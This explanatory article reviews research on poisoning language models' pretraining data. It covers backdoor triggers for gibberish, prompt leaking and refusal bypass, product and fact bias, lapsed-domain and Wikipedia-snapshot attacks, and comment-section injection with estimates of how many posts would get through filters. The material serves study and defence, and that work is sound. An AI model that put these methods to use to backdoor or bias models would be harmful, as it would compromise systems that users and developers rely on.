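# Poisoning the pretraining data of language models with a small number of malicious documents, and the risks in the real world

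## How language models are trained and what it means to poison their data

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. It learns which words tend to follow which from an enormous body of existing text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the finished model behaves as an attacker wants. A poisoned model might produce gibberish when a prompt contains a certain phrase, favour one brand of printer over another or, if it can operate a computer, run a command the attacker chose.

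Since 2024, several research teams have trained models from scratch on text they poisoned, to find out how much planted material an attacker needs. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reported lasting effects from poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple behaviour. The second figure surprised people. Understanding why, and what either figure could mean outside a laboratory, requires knowing roughly how a model is trained.

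### The stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The numbers that determine those probabilities are the model's parameters, or weights, and a "7B" model has about seven billion of them. Training compares the model's predictions on real text with the tokens that actually followed, then adjusts the parameters to make those tokens slightly more probable. Poisoning works because training does this for any text it is given, without checking whether the text is true or who wrote it.

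Developers first collect and clean text, which includes filtering out harmful material and removing duplicates. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model then learns to predict the next token over the whole corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage but is awkward to use because it has not learned to answer questions or follow instructions.

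Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. It usually has several steps:

- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model further on examples of the answers they want.
- In preference training, they supply pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, adjusts the parameters so that the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse.
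- In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers of its own and the training procedure rewards the good ones. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, for instance whether a piece of code works.

Post-training also teaches the model a chat template, the fixed layout that marks where a user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Templates differ between developers, so an outsider who plants text on the web cannot be sure which one a future model will use.

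Pretraining uses far more data than the later stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and training steps are all public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It was followed by training on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and other material, a shorter stage on long documents, and then SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the post-training of the same family, less than one per cent of the pretraining figure.

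This imbalance makes pretraining the natural target for an outsider. Zhang and colleagues point out that companies often check and curate their post-training data by hand, while a pretraining corpus is too big for anyone to verify. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data is also vulnerable because it often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but an attacker needs only a website to poison the web.

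Post-training on clean data may weaken or hide a behaviour that an attacker planted during pretraining. Researchers use the term "persistence" for whether the behaviour remains after post-training. A result measured on a base model is therefore weak evidence by itself about the chatbot that people end up using.

### Backdoors, biases and why tests miss the former

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's vocabulary for such attacks, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. They distinguish it from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself, for example by offering an altered model for others to download and build on.

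The pretraining experiments assume a fairly weak attacker. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the attacker can only add documents, with any content, up to a fixed limit. The attacker does not know the model's design, cannot choose when the documents appear in training, and has no control over post-training.

Such an attacker may plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a word, a string of characters or some circumstance. Zhang and colleagues built three backdoors. The first made the model produce gibberish, the second made it repeat the confidential instructions it had received, and the third was meant to make it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Vassilev and colleagues, who list "trojan" as a near-synonym of "backdoor", say that a trigger must be rare in normal use, or people would trigger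 the backdoor by accident. That requirement now looks less firm, because Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used file paths containing a company's name as a trigger. Such paths are rare elsewhere but could well be common on that company's own machines, so the victim's ordinary work would set off the backdoor.

An attacker can also plant a bias or a false belief that needs no trigger. Zhang and colleagues' fourth attack, belief manipulation, aimed to make models favor one product over a rival or answer a factual question wrongly, such as which of two rivers is longer. Anyone who asks about the topic may get the biased or false answer, and the attacker doesn't need access to the conversation.

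Ordinary tests miss backdoors because the test questions do not contain the trigger. A developer typically measures a model on standard sets of questions about science, reasoning, coding and safety, none of which activates a well-made backdoor. Hu and colleagues compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same size and found that their average scores after pretraining were within one percentage point of each other. They concluded that a capability test on clean inputs "gives no hint" of the backdoor. The developer also cannot try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a common size, allows about two quadrillion different strings of just three tokens.

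A planted bias is in principle easier to expose than a backdoor, since it appears whenever someone asks the right question. But someone has to think of asking it, and a wrong answer about printers or rivers looks much like the mistakes that language models make anyway. A backdoor is better hidden, but the attacker must find a way to get its trigger into the model's input.

### Text in the training data and text read at the time of use

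Many AI products rely on more than the model's parameters. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access and other components. When a user asks about recent events, the system may run a search and insert the pages it finds into the model's input. This is an example of retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching documents and giving them to a model along with the question.

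False text can therefore reach a chatbot's answer through a web search or through the model's training data, and people easily confuse the two. Suppose someone publishes an invented report that a factory has burned down. If a chatbot finds the page an hour later and repeats the claim, the model has not been poisoned, because its parameters have not changed. The error should go away once the page is removed or the search tool skips it. If the report had entered a pretraining corpus, it could have affected the parameters. It might then affect answers to every user of that model, even without web access and long after the original page was gone.

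The routes also differ in timing. A false report published this morning cannot have been in the pretraining data of a finished model, because pretraining takes weeks or months and the company then has to post-train the model and release it. An attacker who wants an effect today has to target the text a model reads while in use. Poisoning pretraining data suits an attacker who can wait and who doesn't mind being unsure which models will be trained on the text, or when.

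Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction based on what the attacker controls. Data poisoning requires control over training data, while indirect prompt injection requires control over a resource, such as a web page or document, that the model processes while in use. The injected text contains instructions, and the attack can succeed because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and may treat a sentence on a web page as an instruction. A page that contains only a falsehood reaches the model the same way but contains no instructions.

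One rough check is to ask the same model the question with search switched off. If it still makes the false claim, the claim probably comes from its parameters. That does not prove poisoning, since the model may have learned an honest error from its training data or made the claim up.

An attacker could use both routes by planting a backdoor in the training data and later putting its trigger on a web page for an agent to read. The page would need no instructions, only a string that looks meaningless to a human reader and has no special effect on an unpoisoned model. Hu and colleagues simulated this by hiding a rare string in material attached to an otherwise harmless task.

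### How researchers measure an attack

The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker wanted. It sounds like a single measure, but studies count in different ways. For one of their backdoors, which switches the model's output from English to German, Souly and colleagues report the percentage of triggered outputs that change language. Hu and colleagues' main figure counts a prompt as a success if the model runs the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. Their reason is that an agent in service meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one hit. That is fair, but it produces much larger numbers. If each try worked independently with a probability of 5 per cent, at least one of 32 would work about 81 per cent of the time:

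$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{32} \approx 0.81$$

An attack's success rate also has to be compared with how the model behaves without the trigger, since a model that misbehaves constantly has no hidden backdoor. Souly and colleagues therefore measure how often the model behaves normally on clean inputs and on inputs that contain a lookalike of the trigger.

Attacks that produce gibberish call for another measure, perplexity, which expresses how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

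$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token in view of the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in fifty, the perplexity would be 50. Fluent prose scores low and random tokens score high. Zhang and colleagues had a separate model judge each response and called it gibberish when the perplexity exceeded 100. Souly and colleagues looked instead at the difference between text generated with the trigger and without it, and treated a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The two thresholds are not interchangeable.

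### Rate, count and the assumption that held until 2025

The size of the corpus matters in all these experiments, and researchers often set it by a rule of thumb. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text, and found that about 20 tokens per parameter was best. A model trained in that proportion is called Chinchilla-optimal. A model with 600 million parameters gets 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion gets 260 billion. Many developers now use far more text per parameter. The 7B version of Olmo 3 had more than 800 tokens per parameter in pretraining, about forty times the Chinchilla-optimal ratio.

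There are two ways to say how much poison a corpus contains. The poison count is the number of poisoned documents. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the corpus, measured in tokens:

$$\text{poisoning rate} = \frac{\text{poison count} \times \text{average tokens per poisoned document}}{\text{tokens in the corpus}}$$

On a corpus of 260 billion tokens, a rate of 0.1 per cent means 260 million poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens, about one six-hundredth as much. The gap widens as the corpus grows:

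| Corpus | 0.1% of the corpus, in tokens | The same in documents of 1,680 tokens | Poisoning rate with 250 such documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600M model, Chinchilla-optimal) | 12 million | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13B model, Chinchilla-optimal) | 260 million | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 5.9 trillion tokens (Olmo 3) | 5.9 billion | about 3.5 million | 0.000007% |

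The bottom row is only a calculation, because the experiments by Souly and colleagues stopped at 260 billion tokens. Counting documents is also an imperfect measure because it ignores their length. The AI company Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, notes that an attacker who is sure of getting one page into a corpus could make that page longer.

Until 2025, researchers on pretraining poisoning generally assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the corpus, whatever its size, and asked what that attacker could do. This assumption implied that larger models were safer, because they train on more clean text and no plausible attacker could add poison fast enough to keep up. As the third column of the table shows, an attacker who needs 0.1 per cent of the corpus must write about 7,000 documents to poison the small model and 155,000 to poison the larger one, and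 must get all of them past the filters. For a corpus of trillions of tokens, the attacker would need millions of documents.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025), a short summary of the study they worked on with Souly, calls this "the common assumption". It came more from how experiments were designed than from any finding. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1 per cent was always 100 million tokens of poison. Comparing those models could not show whether the share or the absolute amount of poison mattered. Separating the two required keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew.

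## How planted text gets into a training corpus: Wikipedia, lapsed domains and comment sections

In experiments that measure how much poisoned text it takes to compromise a model, the researchers add the text to the corpus themselves. An outsider has to place it on a page that a crawler (a program that fetches web pages in bulk) will visit, and keep it there until the crawler comes. The page must then survive the developer's data cleaning.

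Two studies examine whether an attacker could realistically plant text in a training corpus. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies weak points in how particular datasets are distributed to their users. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines the ordinary web and estimates how much of the text an attacker posts in comment sections would end up in a corpus.

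### Web addresses that change hands

The largest collections of captioned images for training AI models are often published as lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the maintainers from distributing the images themselves. Everyone who wants the dataset downloads the images separately, sometimes years later, and by then the content at an address may have changed. Registrars lease domain names for limited periods, and when an owner forgets to renew, whoever buys the lapsed domain decides what later downloaders receive from it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different things at the same address.

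Researchers examined ten image datasets and found lapsed domains for sale in every one. For about $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of the images, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million in LAION-400M. The newer COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because its makers had taken nearly a year to assemble it and some of the domains had lapsed in the meantime.

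Poisoning an old dataset is only worthwhile if people still download it. To check, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, answered every image request with an error message, and logged who made the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images for each of ten target images, or about 0.00025 per cent of the dataset per target. An image-recognition model trained on the altered copy gave the attacker's label to six of the ten targets. A second version of the attack, meant to make a safety filter flag harmless pictures as obscene, succeeded for nine of ten.

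The researchers also checked whether anyone had already carried out this attack by looking for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. The only match in one dataset belonged to a speculator whose site returned an advertisement for every request. They found no matches in LAION-400M.

Buying lapsed domains matters less for language models than the $60 figure suggests. Most text corpora come from archives that store the pages themselves, and a domain's new owner cannot change a page that an archive has already saved. The buyer can only publish new text for the next crawl to collect, as any website owner can.

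### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia is a more direct way into language models. Virtually every pretraining mixture includes it, and developers often give it extra weight, according to Zhang and colleagues, who ran the 2024 experiment. Anyone can edit it, but volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false sentence inserted at a random moment is unlikely to still be there when somebody copies the page.

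Developers, however, copy regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia offers because it forbids crawling the live site. Carlini and colleagues noticed that the software making the snapshots works through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it will reach a given article and edit that article shortly beforehand. The snapshot would keep the edit even after volunteers removed it from the live page. The researchers named this attack frontrunning.

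"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that 6.5 per cent of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would get into a snapshot of the site if they were timed as well as possible. An edit fails if it comes after the snapshot has passed the article, or so early that a volunteer removes it first. The researchers made no edits. They based the estimate on how precisely an outsider could have predicted the timing of past snapshots, and on how quickly edits were reversed over 18 months of Wikipedia's history. They repeated the calculation for 35 other language editions and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one. The median across languages was 8.2 per cent.

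It is safer to read the 6.5 per cent as the chance that one well-timed edit gets in than as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, which is how people usually quote it. The researchers chose pessimistic values for the uncertain timings and allowed only one attempt per article, which lowers the estimate. But they left out limits on how fast an account can edit and bans on misbehaving users, which they say would probably keep an attacker from altering anything near that share of Wikipedia. At a 6.5 per cent success rate, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned articles would have to make about 3,800 edits, enough for the limits and bans to matter.

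Later papers used the 6.5 per cent estimate in ways it doesn't fully support. Zhang and colleagues cited it when they argued that an attacker could plausibly control 0.1 per cent of a corpus. Souly and colleagues took it as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens and converted that into about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, the open corpus behind the first OLMo models. But Carlini and colleagues were counting articles that contained a malicious edit, and an attacker would have to rewrite those articles completely to control all their tokens. The conversion also implies that Wikipedia supplies about 4 per cent of Dolma. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a later version, and 6.5 per cent of that is roughly 0.004 per cent. Some of the gap comes from the change of version and from counting documents instead of tokens, but 0.27 per cent still looks high. If the number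 of poisoned documents matters more than their share, the discrepancy is much less important, since Wikipedia has millions of articles and 250 would be a tiny fraction of them.

### What changed after the disclosure

Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers of all ten datasets before publishing. Six of the datasets now include each image's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular download tool, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

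The hash check stops split-view poisoning completely for those who switch it on, but it also rejects harmless images. Websites routinely resize and recompress their pictures, which changes the hash just as a malicious substitution would. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million still matched the original files. Requiring matching hashes would leave a user with only a third of that dataset. The maintainers of LAION-400M made hashes optional because of such losses. Three more datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

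For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed adding articles to the snapshot in random order, or delaying its release to apply volunteers' corrections first. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report any change to the snapshots.

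Neither remedy works for the web at large. Most of the text in open corpora comes from Common Crawl, a regularly updated public archive of a large sample of the web. Carlini and colleagues point out that it has no trusted original to compare a page against and no editors to catch a malicious change. They add that a legitimate page may change completely between visits.

### Text in comment sections

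Common Crawl supplies 97 per cent of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other open corpora. Graf and colleagues study an attacker who owns no websites and doesn't know which pages a developer will use. The attacker posts text wherever strangers can, on a scale similar to that of comment spam and the bot networks used for political propaganda, but the text is meant for crawlers to collect.

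Their method, HalfLife, splits the journey into three stages and multiplies the probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured})$$

"Injectable" means the attacker can put text on the page, and "captured" means the text is still there after software strips out the page's menus, layout and code. The last term covers the cleaning that turns raw text into a corpus.

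To measure the first stage, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comment systems on 3.4 per cent of them. They replaced existing comments in the saved pages with their own short questions and answers, 37.5 words on average, and ran the edited pages through the text extractor and filters behind Dolma 3. They posted nothing on real websites, but used their own test sites to confirm that a posted comment appears in the page a crawler would fetch.

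| Step | Share that passes | Share of all sampled pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment system | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked addresses | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the filters for English | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes a quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

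The last three steps together let through 5.5 per cent. The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent for the whole process, but the stages multiply to 0.13. Graf and colleagues remark that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is a larger share than Wikipedia makes up of Dolma 3. This comparison makes the attack look more effective than it is, because it sets a share of raw pages against a share of a filtered corpus, assumes that the attacker tries every page in the crawl, and counts a whole page as poisoned when the attacker wrote two or three sentences of it.

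The same analysis ruled out advertisements as a way to plant text on other people's pages. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, because the slots stay empty until a browser runs the page's code and Common Crawl doesn't run it. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared, but inside sealed frames that text extraction cannot read. The little text they could extract was filler from the advertising network or stray code.

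### How many comments for 250 to arrive

If a fraction $s$ of planted documents survives, an attacker who wants 250 to arrive must plant about $250/s$. For pages picked at random from the crawl, $s$ is 0.13 per cent and the attacker has to try about 190,000 of them, nearly all without a comment section. For comments actually posted, the first stage drops out:

$$\frac{250}{0.719 \times 0.055} \approx 6{,}300$$

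Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could easily achieve this. They expect 100,000 to 1 million attempted pages to be enough, even if the survival rate is lower than they measured. They do not estimate the cost.

The true number of attempts could be higher than 190,000, because some pages with comment systems may not let strangers post. In the paper's appendix, about 23 per cent of the pages with comment systems accepted posts from people without an account. That proportion is only indicative, because the appendix counts 372,883 such pages, more than twice the entire sample described in the main text. If the attacker could use only pages that don't require an account, the 190,000 attempts would become more than 800,000. Spam filters and moderators would also remove some of the comments, and without live tests nobody knows how many.

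Common Crawl had already fetched every page in the sample, so the study does not measure the chance that a crawler returns after a comment is posted and before someone deletes it. If only one comment in ten lasted until a crawler's visit, an attacker would need to post 63,000 comments instead of 6,300. However, a real attacker would choose pages with some care, and so might do better than the average for random pages.

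The figure of 250 is the least certain part of the estimate, because nobody has shown that 250 short comments can plant a backdoor. It comes from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents were much longer than a comment. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, less than a thirtieth of the total in those 250 documents.

Graf and colleagues did show that poisoning can bias a model, though the effect was modest. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing comment-style claims that one company is better than its rival, such as Boeing and Airbus. They took this design from Zhang and colleagues. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to two answers, one favouring the attacker's company and the other identical but with the names swapped. An unbiased model would give the attacker's answer the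 higher probability about half the time. The 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 52.5 per cent of the time without poison, 63.7 per cent when 0.001 per cent of its training tokens were poisoned, and 71.5 per cent at 0.1 per cent.

Supervised fine-tuning on clean data removed most of this. At 0.001 per cent, the preference fell to 53.6 per cent, compared with 51.3 per cent for a clean model after the same fine-tuning. The smaller models generally kept more of the bias than the larger ones. The experiment did not include preference training or reinforcement learning, so it does not show how much of the bias would remain in a finished chatbot.

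These doses are also far above 250 comments. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, and 0.001 per cent of that is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At the measured survival rate, an attacker would need to post more than 250,000 comments to get 10,000 into the corpus, and the result would be a shift of about two percentage points after fine-tuning. A smaller dose might also have had an effect, but the study did not test one.

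### Whether heavy filtering keeps planted text out

Developers throw away most of what they crawl. In Graf and colleagues' test, the filters discarded 94.5 per cent of the pages whose planted comment had made it into plain text.

The filters discarded most pages because they were too short, too repetitive, not in English, or poorly written by the classifier's standards, not because they contained poison. A few planted sentences in a comment section hardly affect any of those criteria, so the text is kept or discarded along with its host page. Altered pages passed 5.5 per cent of the time, compared with 7.2 per cent for the same kind of page with its original comments. That is about a quarter fewer, although the researchers don't regard the difference as significant. Filtering of this sort multiplies the attacker's work by a constant factor, about 25 here. If a backdoor needs a fixed number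 of documents, the attacker can compensate by posting more.

Deduplication removes just as large a share of documents but helps even less against planted text. Removing exact copies cut *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset built from twelve years of Common Crawl, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. But an article with a planted comment under it is not a copy of another document. When Graf and colleagues added a step that removes duplicate documents, just as much of the planted text survived. A method that compares passages instead of whole documents might catch the same comment on thousands of pages, unless the attacker had a language model reword it each time.

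*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a second test of the objection, using material that people had actually put on the web. It studied tools that opponents of AI use to feed useless or misleading pages to crawlers, including a service that generates fluent but faulty text and code. The researchers checked a sample of the service's output by hand and found errors in about two thirds of it. They also ran the output through four public cleaning pipelines, three for text and one for code. The last column below applies the calculation from the previous section to their results, assuming that a crawler has already stored the page or, for code, that the file is in a public repository.

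| Planted material | Pipeline | Survival | Needed for 250 to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments (Graf and colleagues) | Dolma 3 | 4% | about 6,300 |
| Faulty text (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues) | C4 | 50.8% | about 490 |
| Faulty text | FineWeb | 13.0% | about 1,900 |
| Faulty text | DCLM | 0.1% | about 250,000 |
| Faulty code | StarCoder2 | 93.6% | about 270 |

The same text is five hundred times as likely to survive one pipeline as another, so no single survival rate describes filtering. DCLM looks like a strong defence because it removes nearly everything, keeping only 0.2 per cent of ordinary pages from Common Crawl. Its quality classifier, taken alone, scored 42.6 per cent of the faulty text above the threshold for keeping a page, against 11.2 per cent of genuine English pages. Code is more worrying, because the pipeline checks whether a file looks like proper code but not whether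 it works. Real source code passed at 95.0 per cent, barely more than faulty code.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also searched the archives for such material. Of eight sites that people had announced online as serving it, three had generated pages in Common Crawl between January and June 2026, totaling 564 different documents. One page of machine-generated nonsense from 2025 had also entered FineWeb, a corpus that anyone can download and train on. These findings show that planted text reaches real corpora, but they don't show whether it causes harm. The page in FineWeb was meant to waste a crawler's time and contained no backdoor, the three sites all belonged to the tools' developers, and the researchers trained no model on the material.

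Rewriting is one kind of processing that affects poison differently from ordinary text. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini do this to pages containing the four kinds of poison from the 2024 experiment. Gibberish survived in 1.2 per cent of the documents, and text that taught a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0 per cent. Harmful answers survived in 70 per cent, but the trigger meant to unlock them survived in only 6.7 per cent. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3 per cent. Rewriting therefore removes most of the odd-looking triggers that backdoors depend on, but leaves most fluent false claims in place.

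### What large developers keep private

All of these figures describe public pipelines. The biggest AI companies run their own crawlers and, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note, do not publish what they fetch or store. Graf and colleagues warn that those crawlers may differ from Common Crawl in which sites they visit, how often they return and what they discard. Outsiders cannot tell whether a given company strips out comments, rewrites its web text or takes most of its data from licensed sources, and any of these would change the survival rate a great deal. Neither study tested a company's private filters, which could be much better than the public ones at catching planted text or about as good.

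Keeping filters secret at least makes it harder for an attacker to test a comment before posting it. When developers release their filters along with their data, as the Allen Institute does, anyone can run that test. Graf and colleagues simulated this by having GPT-4.1 draft comments, see which ones survived the public filters and try again. Survival did not improve significantly over successive rounds.

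## The 2024 experiment that poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data

Pretraining a large language model is expensive, so until 2024 researchers poisoned models during the later, cheaper stages of training. Zhang and colleagues were, by their own account, the first to pretrain models on poisoned text, turn them into chatbots with clean data and check how much of the attack remained. They explain one of their four attacks, the one on refusals, quite differently in the first version of the paper, released in October 2024, and the revised version, released in 2025.

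### The models and the poisoned chats

The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, using the public code for OLMo, the predecessor of Olmo 3. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens sampled from Dolma, about 5 per cent of a full OLMo training run. In the main experiments, 100 million of those tokens, or 0.1 per cent, were poisoned data inserted at random positions. The researchers trained a separate set of models for each attack.

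Post-training used two public datasets, one of helpful conversations and one meant to teach safe answers. The researchers used a classifier to remove unsafe answers from the second dataset. They then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same data, with no poison in either step.

The researchers wrote the poisoned documents as chats between a user and an assistant, because they wanted to affect a chatbot. To mimic an attacker who doesn't know the future model's chat template, they used the templates of five existing models and left out OLMo's own. OLMo marks conversation turns with special tokens that ordinary text does not produce. Any effect that lasted through post-training therefore had to carry over from the other chat formats to OLMo's.

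| Attack | What the poisoned chats contained | Before post-training | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | A request with the trigger, then random characters | Random characters, no rate reported | Gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Prompt leaking | A request with the trigger, then the same request repeated | Near-perfect repetition in a sample | More leaked than from clean models under a handwritten attack, except at 604M |
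| Refusals | A harmful request with the trigger, then a harmful answer | Incoherent answer in a sample | No consistent rise in harmful answers |
| Belief manipulation | A comparison, then an answer favouring the attacker's choice | Attacker's brand recommended in a sample | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

The paper has little data from before post-training because base models are not built for conversation, which made most of the attacks hard to score at that stage. Zhang and colleagues show only a few samples from the 7B models, so readers cannot calculate what fraction of each attack post-training removed. They also call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after SFT and DPO compared with an unpoisoned model. This low threshold means the term covers both a backdoor that works every time and a bias of a few percentage points.

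### Gibberish and leaked prompts

The gibberish attack was the strongest. Some of the post-trained models produced gibberish every time the prompt contained the trigger, and without it their answers were indistinguishable in perplexity from a clean model's. The researchers suggest that a publisher might want such a backdoor, because putting the trigger on its own pages could stop chatbots from using the articles they retrieve.

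This was also the only attack that the researchers repeated with less poison, since every new rate meant pretraining all five sizes again. At 0.01 per cent it worked about as well as at 0.1 per cent, and at 0.001 per cent, or 1 million tokens, it still clearly survived SFT and DPO. They report no clear effect at the lowest rate, 0.0001 per cent, which is 100,000 tokens. (The 420,000 poisoned tokens in Souly and colleagues' later 250-document experiment fall between those two amounts.)

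The 0.001 per cent figure should not be applied to the other attacks. Gibberish is probably the easiest of the four behaviours to learn, because almost any string of random characters counts as a success.

For prompt leaking, the researchers measured how much of the prompt reappeared, in the right order, in the model's answer:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of prompt and answer}}{\text{length of the prompt}}$$

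The researchers took the highest value from up to ten answers per prompt, since an attacker can usually ask more than once. They compared the poisoned models with clean models given a handwritten request designed to make them reveal their instructions. The backdoor did worse than that request on the 604M model but better on the larger ones, and its advantage grew with repeated tries. The poison therefore increased leakage, but by less than a comparison with no leakage would suggest, because clean models also leak their prompts when asked in the right way.

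Zhang and colleagues write that the 7B model, before post-training, reproduced a 50-token prompt exactly, but the answer they print leaves out a passage from the middle of the prompt.

### The attack on refusals

The third attack was meant to make models answer harmful requests. The researchers put the trigger after such requests from a standard test set and had a classifier judge the replies. Poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean models did.

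In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues concluded that safety training had overwritten the backdoor. They contrasted this with *Sleeper Agents*, an earlier 2024 study in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training often failed to remove a backdoor. Hubinger's team had planted theirs by fine-tuning finished models on large amounts of malicious data, which suggested that backdoors from pretraining might be easier to remove.

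The revised version withdraws that explanation. Zhang and colleagues now say that the models could not reliably produce the harmful answers even before safety training. The attack works only if the model can write a coherent reply to a request it has never seen, and these models had learned too little about conversation to do that. The trigger did change their answers, but mostly by making them incoherent.

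Citing this experiment as evidence that post-training removes such backdoors is therefore misleading, because there was no working backdoor to remove. A more capable model, or one trained on more poisoned data, might learn the behaviour, and the experiment cannot show whether SFT and DPO would then remove it. Zhang and colleagues infer from the failure that this attack may be hard to carry out through pretraining alone, which seems fair for models as weak as theirs.

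### Belief manipulation

The fourth attack is the closest to biased advice because it needs no trigger. The researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products, such as Pfizer and Moderna or Netflix and Amazon Prime Video, and picked the favoured one at random. They added 50 factual comparisons in which the favoured answer was always false, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest or that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions with two answers each, one favouring each side. The researchers put 40 of each pair's questions into the poisoned chats and kept the other ten for testing.

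A test counted as a success if the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the opposite one. Poisoned models did this more often than clean models for both products and facts, and still did after SFT and DPO. The increases appear only in a chart, whose scale ends at 25 percentage points. The effect was much smaller than that of the gibberish attack, but a shift of even ten points in which product a popular chatbot recommends could be worth a lot of money to the seller.

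The test is also indirect, because it only compares two prepared answers. A model that leans very slightly towards the false answer counts the same as one that is sure of it, and either might not use that wording when it writes freely. The samples of free writing printed in the paper are more worrying. Asked about Texas and California, the post-trained 7B model replied that Texas was slightly smaller and made up an area for each state. In another sample, a model that had not yet been post-trained recommended the attacker's brand of printer and praised its paper handling and ink management. The paper's examples of poisoned chats make their claims in a single sentence, so the models seem to have added the supporting details. Two samples chosen by the researchers cannot show how often this happened.

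The poison for each false belief made up less than 0.1 per cent of the data. Zhang and colleagues list seven poisoning settings, presumably the four attacks at the full rate and the gibberish attack at three lower rates. If so, all 100 pairs shared 100 million poisoned tokens, which leaves about a million per pair, or 0.001 per cent of the corpus. Each pair had only 40 questions, and the chats were short, so the model must have read each one hundreds of times. A real attacker would have to reword the copies, because developers routinely remove duplicates.

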